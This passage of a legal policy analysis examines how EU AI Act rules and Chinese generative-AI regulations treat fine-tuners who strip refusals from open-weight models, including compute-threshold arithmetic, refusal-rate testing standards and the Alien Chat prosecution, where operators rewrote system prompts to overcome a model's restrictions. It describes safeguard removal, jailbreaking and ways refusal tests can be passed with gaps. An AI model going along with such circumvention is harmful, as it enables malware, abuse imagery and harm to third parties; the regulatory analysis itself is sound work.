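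Of these measures, only filtering the training data reduces what a model can do once its refusals are removed, and it works best for specialised knowledge. Tamper-resistant training delays removal, staged release delays when outsiders can attempt it on their own machines, and a licence does not change the weights.

Worst-case testing can persuade a developer to filter more, wait longer or keep the weights private, although it does not itself change the released model. It also leaves a record of what the developer knew and when. Records of filtering and of a staged release can also show that the developer took care, provided they include the results and the reasons for going ahead. A duty to test and document is far easier to meet than a duty to prevent removal, because a regulator can check the records without expecting the developer to control everyone who downloads the model. The expense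 would still be a problem for small developers if the law required them to imitate an attacker with a million dollars to spend.

A developer's record of its precautions can also become evidence against it. A company that tested its model with the safeguards removed, found it dangerous and released it anyway would struggle to argue in a negligence case that it could not have foreseen the harm. Some developers may therefore avoid testing if it is voluntary, an option that a legal duty to test would remove.

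## The European Union: when a fine-tuner becomes a provider

European Union law requires the *provider* of an AI model, normally its original developer, to test and document the model. A fine-tuner takes on such duties only if their change is large enough for the law to treat the result as a new model with a new provider. In practice, this depends almost entirely on how much computing power the fine-tuner used, which is a poor indicator of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

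The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates models and systems separately. A model is, roughly, the trained weights. A system is a working product that contains a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The rules for models matter to anyone who changes weights, and those for systems matter once somebody builds the changed model into a product.

The AI Act does not specify when a modified model gets a new provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They concern only the Act, so they do not determine who must pay compensation.

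### Who counts as a provider

A provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based.

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP could be.

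Uploading a model to a public platform for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. In the European Commission's example, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's platform is the provider, and the platform is not. It is less clear whether the programmer in the invented case, who uploaded a model without its safeguards under a pseudonym, is also a provider. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, but a hobbyist with nothing to gain might argue that their upload was not commercial, and the Commission's examples do not include such a person.

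### The test for a modified model

The test begins with who made the change. If the original developer retrains its own model, or pays someone to do it, the result is legally the same model and the developer's existing duties continue. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that all later development by the original provider, before or after release, counts as work on the same model.

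When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer supplies the data but the company keeps the weights. The European Commission would decide case by case which of them had modified the model. It regards control of the weights as an important factor, which suggests that the company would count as the modifier.

If an outsider made the change, the Commission asks whether it significantly altered the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers, for example to public health or security, that are specific to the most advanced models. The Commission compares this with EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

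Few fine-tuners could apply such a test with confidence, so the Commission added an indicative threshold. A fine-tuner becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret, so the Commission set fixed figures to use instead for fine-tuners who cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it.

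| Original model | Does the fine-tuner know the original compute, or can they estimate it? | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Yes | One third of the original compute |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | No | One third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | No | One third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

### A worked example

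For many language models, the European Commission accepts a standard approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how the weight should change.

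Suppose the laboratory in the invented case trained a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is enough to make the model general-purpose, but well below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The threshold for a fine-tuner is a third of the total, or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Now suppose the programmer removes the refusals by training the model on 1 million tokens of harmful requests and compliant answers:

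6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The threshold is about 670,000 times higher. If the programmer could not find or estimate the original compute, the lower substitute threshold would apply, which would still be about 79,000 times higher.

The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out. Under the one-third rule, a fine-tuner who retrains all the weights therefore becomes a provider by training on about 670 billion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used in this case. Someone who wants to remove refusals has no reason to use nearly that many. Someone who edits the weights directly does no further training, so the change takes even less compute.

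The Commission had earlier proposed a much lower fixed threshold for modifications, around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The programmer would also have been far below that. But Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours of work on GLM-5.3 come to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at half their full speed, the rate the Commission assumes in its own examples. A company that released such a copy would have crossed the draft threshold. The experienced team in Anthropic's estimate would have stayed below it, because it would need only 600 hours. Two equally effective removals could therefore have fallen on different sides of even the lower threshold because one team was more efficient.

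### Whether removing refusals could count anyway

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in theory find a significant change at a lower level of compute. Any one of the three kinds of change is enough, so a change in systemic risk counts even if capabilities stay the same. A model that can help plan a biological attack is more dangerous to the public when it no longer refuses to help. Some lawyers' summaries are consistent with this argument. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core of the test and the compute figure as a rule of thumb, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the assessment is case by case.

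The argument does not work for most models. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A small or mid-range model may be dangerous once its safeguards are removed, but it has no systemic risk, as the Act defines it, for the fine-tuner to change.

The argument is stronger for a systemic-risk model, but the Commission's treatment of safeguards complicates it. A developer can ask the Commission to take its model out of the systemic-risk class, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. A fine-tuner could reply that removing the safeguards did not create the risk, since it was there all along. The Commission's best answer would be that the test concerns a change in risk, and an existing risk can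 still grow. That seems the better reading of the wording, since the Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, which would be pointless if mitigation made no difference.

The Commission has weakened its position, however, by stating the rule more categorically elsewhere. Its *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported the rule in similar terms. A fine-tuner who relied on the FAQ would have a good argument against a fine. The Commission could rewrite its guidelines to name refusal removal as a significant change, and it has promised to review them as technology develops. Until then, a fine-tuner who removes refusals with little compute is unlikely to become a provider,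 even of a systemic-risk model.

### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission wanted to keep most fine-tuners out of the rules, and it says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Without that threshold, a firm that adapts a model to Portuguese contract law would owe much the same paperwork as the company that trained it.

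The European Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. It made the threshold relative so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. With a fixed threshold, training on the same documents could make someone the provider of a large model but not of a small one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach the threshold, but it expects more to do so as fine-tuners use more compute, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

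*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the most dangerous modifications take negligible compute, so regulation misses them. The arithmetic above supports this. Compute is a reasonable measure for some of a new provider's duties, because a fine-tuner who uses a lot of it has probably used a lot of new data, and other people may need to know where that data came from. But it is a poor measure of lost safeguards, since the programmer removes all the refusals with little compute and takes on no duties.

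The European Commission justifies putting safety duties on fine-tuners who cross the threshold partly by saying that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the systemic risk. But developers can easily foresee small modifications that remove refusals, because researchers have published them since 2023. By the same reasoning, the original developer of a systemic-risk model should plan for such small modifications. If the original model has no systemic risk, the rules for models do not require anyone to plan for them.

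A threshold based on lost refusals would also have problems. A bank that fine-tuned a model on customer service calls would have to test it for dangerous answers just to find out whether the law applied. Two honest testers could get different results, whereas the Commission asks only that compute estimates be accurate to within 30%. A narrower rule for people who remove refusals on purpose would avoid most of these problems, but regulators would have to prove intent, and the rule would not cover accidental losses, such as any caused by the bank's fine-tuning.

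### What a fine-tuner who qualifies must do

A fine-tuner who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53 of the Act. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

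These duties cover only the modification. The fine-tuner must document what they changed and summarise the data they added, but does not have to reconstruct how the original developer built the model. The original developer keeps its own duties, and Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that both may have to comply.

None of the four duties concerns refusals. A fine-tuner could use 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train the 70-billion-weight model further, remove its refusals in the process and comply with Article 53 by describing the work accurately. A software firm that wanted to build on the model might at least learn from the documentation that the refusals had been removed.

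If the original is a systemic-risk model, however, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will meet it, and state the compute used. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a misuser might; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

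The European Commission limits a fine-tuner's documentation duties to the modification, but it does not repeat that limit when it sets out the fine-tuner's Article 55 duties. The duties differ because a modification can be documented separately from the model but usually can't be tested for safety separately. Whether the model helps someone build a weapon depends on what it learned in its original training as well as on the fine-tuning.

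Very few people will take on these duties by modifying someone else's model. A third of 10^25 FLOP is about 1.9 million GPU-hours on a modern data-centre chip running at half speed. At the $2 an hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3, that would cost nearly $4 million, compared with about $4,400 for removing the refusals.

### What the original developer owes

Article 53 applies in full to the original developer. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it does not require the developer to train refusals into the model or make them hard to remove. The developer must tell companies that build on the model what its acceptable use policy is and what the model can and cannot do, which might prompt a careful firm to add its own safeguards.

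Developers of open models can be exempt from part of Article 53. They need not write either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative if the model has no systemic risk, its licence is free and open-source, and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption rests on the idea that published weights and information already provide transparency. Under it, fine-tuners and deployers have no right under Article 53 to a description of an open model's safety training, although they might want one most.

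The European Commission would deny the exemption to a developer that charges for access, or whose licence allows only research use, forbids redistribution or requires large companies to negotiate separate terms. The licence may include proportionate terms against *uses* that seriously threaten public safety, but it must let anyone alter the model without restrictions. A clause against ransomware could therefore be compatible with the exemption, while a clause against removing refusals might not be, because it restricts modification itself. The Commission's guidelines do not address such a clause. If it does rule out the exemption, a developer that tried to protect its safeguards by licence would take on more paperwork than one that used the MIT licence.

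Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt its developer from the duties for systemic-risk models. Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's "lifecycle", which the European Commission interprets as lasting from the start of the large pre-training run through the model's availability and use. After release, a developer can still test newly discovered attacks, warn users and report incidents, but most measures against refusal removal are only possible before release.

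### The Code of Practice on foreseeable removal

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific commitments. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Other developers must show in other ways that they meet these duties, and can expect more requests for information.

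A developer that signs the safety chapter must account for the removal of safeguards at several points. The chapter lists a model's vulnerability to guardrail removal among the sources of systemic risk. The developer's safety measures must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and the developer must consider how it plans to release the model. In testing, it must try to draw out the model's abilities with methods that match what realistic misusers could do, which can include fine-tuning.

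Together, these commitments make it hard for a signatory to publish a model's weights if trained refusals are its only safeguard, because an honest assessment has to assume that someone will remove the refusals. The developer has to show that the risk would still be acceptable, perhaps because it filtered the training data or because tests of a copy without the refusals found little danger, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss. If it cannot, the chapter points towards keeping the weights private. It does not ban open release, and it lets the developer set much of the standard for acceptable risk.

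The Code also requires signatories to decide who inside the company handles these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. For an open release, the company would have to name someone to own the risk that outsiders remove the model's safeguards.

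### Keeping a model out of the European market

A developer can avoid the duties for a model by keeping it off the EU market, but another company's product may bring it there. For example, a laboratory outside the EU might supply its model to a software firm, also outside the EU, that sells a product containing the model in France. The European Commission would then treat the model as placed on the EU market and the laboratory as its provider.

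The laboratory can prevent this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distribution and use, including use inside other companies' products. If the firm still sells its product in France, it becomes the provider of the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also explains. The one-third threshold is irrelevant because the firm becomes the provider even if it has not modified the model.

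This could give the heaviest duties to the party that knows least about the model. The firm would have to document a model it did not train and, if the model has systemic risk, test it and reduce its dangers. The rule gives firms a good reason to respect the exclusion, provided they know about it. But people who upload modified versions often leave out the restrictions, so a firm that uses the programmer's copy might become a provider without realising. It is also doubtful whether a sentence in a licence would count as a clear exclusion if the laboratory let people in the EU download the file anyway.

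### Products built on a modified model

Article 25 of the Act, which does not use a compute threshold, covers *high-risk* systems, such as those used to sort job applications, decide who gets a loan or control critical infrastructure. A company other than the original provider takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

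A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original compliance assessment, and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The requirements include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a recruitment agency fine-tunes the model inside a tool for ranking applicants and makes the tool easy to manipulate, the agency could become the tool's provider, even if the training cost only a few dollars. The original provider is then no longer the provider of the modified system. It generally still has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

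Article 25 therefore depends more on the effects of a change than the test for models does, but it covers only certain fields. The high-risk list does not include writing malware or giving advice about pathogens. The software firm in the invented case sells a coding assistant for security testing, which would not normally be high-risk, so Article 25 would not apply to the firm even though its product helped a criminal attack a clinic.

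A firm can also make its product high-risk by describing its uses too broadly. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude those uses. None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

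### The ban on sexual-image systems

The same amending law added a prohibition that comes closer to regulating missing safeguards directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this ban as the ninth prohibited practice.

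As Mayer Brown explains, the ban prevents anyone from placing a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content, or from placing any system on the market, whatever its purpose, without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content. Deployers also may not use a system to create it. The ban covers images, video and audio.

The rule on safety measures matters most for modified models. Suppose a fine-tuner removes the safeguards from an open image model, and a company sells the modified model in the EU as a general art tool. The company breaks the law if it adds no reasonable protection of its own, even if it has no interest in sexual images. It does not matter how much compute the fine-tuner used, whether the removal was deliberate or whether the company knew about it. The rule applies to the whole system, not just the weights, so the company can comply by filtering requests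 and outputs.

It is less certain whether the ban covers a fine-tuner who only uploads weights. The ban applies to systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The fine-tuner could therefore argue that the ban does not yet cover them. That argument would be weaker if they published the weights with a ready-made program for generating images.

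It is also unclear how much the rule demands of an original developer that releases both weights and software. If someone else removes working safeguards that the developer included, the developer can argue that its measures were reasonable. A regulator might reply that safeguards a user can switch off in a minute were never reasonable. By 5 December 2026 the ban had applied for only three days, so regulators and courts had not had time to settle the point.

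### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able, through its AI Office, to demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

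The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office asked developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients or mention modified copies. A company that ignores a request can expect another, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

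The question about monitoring is awkward for developers of open-weight models. They can search public platforms for versions with the safeguards removed and read incident reports, but they cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The one-third rule has the same weakness, because a fine-tuner estimates their own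 compute and may be the only one with the records.

The Commission's draft procedural rules, described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. That could help when a problem comes to light long after a model's release.

People outside the Commission can start a case too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that anyone can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and that companies building on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. A software firm could use that channel if a developer withheld required documentation. Enforcement against high-risk systems and their deployers depends largely on national authorities, and 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which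 authority would be their contact point.

These powers work best against a large company with a known address and European customers. Even then, an order to withdraw a model would not affect copies already downloaded. Against the pseudonymous programmer, a regulator would first have to identify them and then show that they are a provider.

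## China: the public service provider answers for what the model says

Chinese law places most duties on whoever offers a model to the public. A business that fine-tunes a model and offers it to customers in mainland China is responsible for what the model generates, even if the fine-tuning took little computing power. Someone who publishes the same weights without running a service has far fewer duties, and perhaps none under the rules for generative AI.

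China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other national bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

### Who counts as a provider

Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer a generative AI service, including through an API. Unlike a provider under the EU's rules for models, a Chinese provider need not have trained or changed the model. A software firm that builds someone else's model into an app open to the public is a provider, and so is a company that offers the public access to the model through an API.

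Article 2 limits the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the mainland public. The rules do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A bank can give a fine-tuned assistant to its own staff, and a university laboratory can remove a model's refusals to study the effect, without becoming a provider. If the bank later opens the assistant to its customers, the rules apply from that day, even if the model's weights have not changed.

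It is less clear when business customers count as the public. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided AI companies through the official procedures. Some industry insiders reported that regulators interpret "public-facing" broadly and might apply it to products meant only for companies.

If a service run from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

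In the invented case, the software firm would be a provider if it sold its coding assistant to the public in China. The programmer is harder to classify, but on a plain reading of Articles 2 and 22 they have not offered a generative AI service, because they uploaded a file that generates nothing until someone runs it. The same reasoning applies to the laboratory that trained the original model, if it only published the weights.

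### Responsibility for content

Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of online content. On an ordinary website, the person who writes a post is its producer and the platform only carries it. No person writes a chatbot's answers, so the Measures treat the company behind the service as their producer. Telling a regulator that another firm trained the model would be a weak defence.

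Article 4 lists content that providers must keep out, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false or harmful information. Providers must also take measures against discrimination and respect other people's privacy, reputation and intellectual property.

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the content to the authorities. If it discovers that a customer is using the service for illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep the records and report the activity. The software firm would have to do all of this once it learned that a customer had used its assistant to write ransomware.

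A provider that holds the weights can more easily meet the duty to correct the model. A bank with its own fine-tuned copy can retrain it, while a firm that only has API access can filter the answers but needs the model's owner to change the weights.

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own, but Article 21 refers regulators to the penalties in other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. Suspected crimes go to the police and the courts.

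### Testing and filing before a launch

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise found that, in practice, this covers typical chatbots and image generators open to the public.

Two filing procedures apply. The CAC wrote the first in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed. A company could file up to ten working days after its service started, and the lawyers regarded the filing as largely a formality. For generative AI, the CAC added a second procedure that takes much longer. The company submits its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions, its user agreement and a report on its own safety tests. It also gives the authorities accounts to try the model before launch. There may be several rounds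 of testing, with the company retraining the model in between, until the CAC is satisfied.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang quoted lawyers as saying that many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since they indicate that the authorities can keep a public product offline. We don't know how often they do so, because the CAC publishes only successful filings, of which there were 190 by August 2024, and a company that falls short can adjust its model and try again. The lawyers contradicted one another on some details and described a procedure that kept changing, so their account may not match current practice.

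The advantage of this system is that officials can examine a model for lost refusals before customers use it. But they can examine only the models that companies submit, and a criminal who runs a model stripped of its safeguards on rented machines has no reason to submit it.

### A bank that fine-tunes a filed model

Suppose the bank takes an open-weight model that its developer has already filed, trains it on transcripts of customer service calls, and plans to offer it as a chatbot on the bank's website. Many businesses do something similar. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda, say that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch a product as soon as they have connected a large model to it.

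If the bank called the filed model directly, for example through the developer's API, it would normally go through a lighter procedure with the CAC's local office. Chinese officials call this procedure *dengji* (registration), as opposed to *bei'an* (filing). It can be lighter because the model itself has already gone through filing.

That reason no longer holds once the bank has changed the weights, because its customers will use a model that nobody in government has tested. The cautious reading is therefore that the bank needs a full filing in its own name. The Interim Measures do not expressly settle the point. They have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule and set no amount of retraining below which the original developer's filing would still cover the bank. Bit Wise's interviewees said companies' experiences of filing differed, so a prudent bank would ask the local office first.

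Fine-tuning also brings the bank under Article 7, which covers training. The bank must use data and models from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. It must also have consent, or another legal basis, for using any personal information, and transcripts of customers discussing their accounts contain a lot of it.

Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes a 2024 technical document in which China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies not to build public services on another developer's model unless that model was registered with the authorities. Geopolitechs pointed out that enforcing this would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Meta's Llama 2. The 2025 national standard, which grew out of that document, dropped this requirement. The bank may therefore have more freedom to choose a foreign model, but if it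 did, it would have no earlier Chinese filing to cite.

The original developer's remaining duties depend on whether it runs a service itself. If it has its own public chatbot or API, it is the provider of that service and must file, monitor and correct it. Separate rules from 2022 on "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI, also require filings from companies that supply the technology behind other people's services. Baidu, for instance, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and again for the products it sells to businesses. But if the developer has only published the weights, the Interim Measures do not require it to test the bank's version or help repair it.

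### How the national standard tests a model

The bank would find the details of the assessment in GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, so the document does not bind companies as the Interim Measures do. But its stated purpose is to support filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. Geopolitechs made the same point about the 2024 document, which had no legal force either. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

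The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five involve commercial violations and seven involve violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter for sensitive services such as medical or financial information. The provider builds three question banks around these risks and updates them at least once a month.

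| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested by hand | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

For the first bank, the provider also uses software, such as a keyword search or a classification model, to check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, and must again reach 90%.

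The 90% figure is a requirement in the main text. The two refusal figures come from an appendix of reference methods that assessors can use to check a more general requirement. A service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others.

The limit on needless refusals stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse almost everything. The third bank has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health, so a model that declined every question touching on politics would fail.

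This method can catch lost refusals whatever caused them. Suppose the original model refused 291 of the 300 sampled questions, or 97%, and the bank's copy refuses 282, or 94%. The copy needs 285 to pass, so it fails, even though the bank's data was harmless and its training used a tiny fraction of the EU rule's compute threshold. A copy whose safeguards were removed on purpose, like Anthropic's edited GLM-5.3, would probably fail by far more.

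The 90% requirement also applies to the model's direct output, before other software processes it, so the bank cannot meet it by adding a filter. A provider also needs a procedure for repeating its internal assessment after important updates, so the bank should test again if it retrains the chatbot on new transcripts.

The tests have weaknesses too. The provider writes its own questions, although the authorities can ask others through their test accounts. The bank of questions the model should refuse covers only the 17 risks in the first two groups, with a minimum of 20 questions on each. If the bank has 500 questions, a model could answer all 20 on one risk, refuse the other 480 and still score 96%.

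The list of 31 risks does not mention malware or biological weapons by name. An assessor could put questions about them under terrorism, national security or a catch-all entry for other illegal content, but could also fill all three question banks without including any. The software firm in the invented case might therefore pass with a model that had lost only its refusals about hacking, the loss that made the attack on the clinic possible.

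The standard also covers safeguards outside the model. Providers have to screen what users type, suspend anyone who repeatedly enters illegal content and employ enough people to monitor the service. If the model runs on a customer's own device, the provider must include software that reviews the output, keeps safety logs and receives updates. A developer that publishes only the model's weights could not guarantee any of these safeguards.

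### Political refusals

The first group of risks includes terrorism, pornography, inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The 95% refusal rate therefore covers political requests as well as dangerous ones. Fine-tuners abroad have deliberately removed the political refusals from Chinese models. A company that launched one of these modified models for the public in China would break the same rules as a company whose model had begun to promote violence.

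The Chinese government treats these as parts of one problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists their purposes as healthy development, national security, the public interest and the protection of people's rights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the official thinking to Xi Jinping's 2014 declaration that security is a precondition of development. On this view, a chatbot that addresses millions of people should meet the same rules as other media, and the state should act before unrest begins.

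Critics call this censorship. A true statement about a massacre or a corrupt official can harm the national image, and a ban on such statements protects the government from its own citizens. Bit Wise points out that if filing works as a licence, it gives the state a much stronger tool for social control, though the state might later use it to govern dangers from the most advanced models. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected the official tests to focus mainly on controlling content, which is a reason to doubt how much the tests reveal about whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks.

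Combining the two kinds of refusal also makes the scores harder to interpret. A fine-tuned model may fail because it now explains how to hurt people or because it now discusses the Tiananmen Square protests frankly, and the overall percentage would not show which.

### The Alien Chat case

Some providers can be held directly liable under criminal law. Alien Chat, launched in June 2023, was a companion app in which users talked with invented characters. In December 2026 a Shanghai court upheld prison sentences for two people who had developed and run it, because the characters produced sexual content for paying users.

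Xu Shaoda of the *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026) summarises the trial court's findings. The defendants connected the app to an overseas language model. To overcome the model's moral restrictions, they wrote and revised its system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. The app attracted about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and took more than 3.6 million yuan in membership fees. Police examined 12,495 sections of chat from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classed 3,618 sections (29%) as obscene and found obscene chats from 141 of the 150 users.

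The authorities had trouble deciding which crime the defendants had committed. Liu Siwei of the *Beijing News* (2026) reports that police opened the case as illegal use of an information network and detained one defendant for producing obscene material for profit. Prosecutors then charged the defendants with *disseminating* such material. In September 2025 the Xuhui District Court convicted them of *producing* it, partly because the defendants had used prompts to get around the model's restrictions. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

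Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case in January 2026 and adjourned it to consider expert evidence on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). After a second hearing in May, the court gave its final judgment on 3 December. It changed the offence to producing *and* disseminating obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged.

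The Alien Chat defendants gave the model instructions but did not retrain it. The trial court's reasoning would still seem to apply to a fine-tuner who removes a model's refusals in order to sell obscene chats, since that person also defeats the restrictions on purpose and for money. It would not apply to the bank, which had no such purpose. It also does not settle whether the programmer who only uploads weights would be liable, because the defendants ran the service and collected the fees. The offence concerns obscene material, so the case offers little guidance on a model that helps with malware. The convictions rest on criminal law, and the app was launched two months before the Interim Measures took effect.

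A second case may come closer to fine-tuning. According to the OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026), a former game programmer named Zheng and his team modified an image model to get past its safety controls, and a court in Zhejiang province sentenced them for producing and distributing illegal content. It is unclear from the OECD's summary whether they changed the model's weights or got around the controls another way. In an account of what appears to be the same case, published by the Suibin County People's Procuratorate (2026), Chinese prosecutors put the business's turnover at over 170,000 yuan and the number of obscene images in the tens of thousands. The OECD puts the number of images in the hundreds of thousands.

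### Whether publishing weights is regulated

No binding Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to have a model's safeguards approved before it publishes the weights. The Interim Measures cover services. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state in general terms to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but does not specify what a developer must do before an open release.

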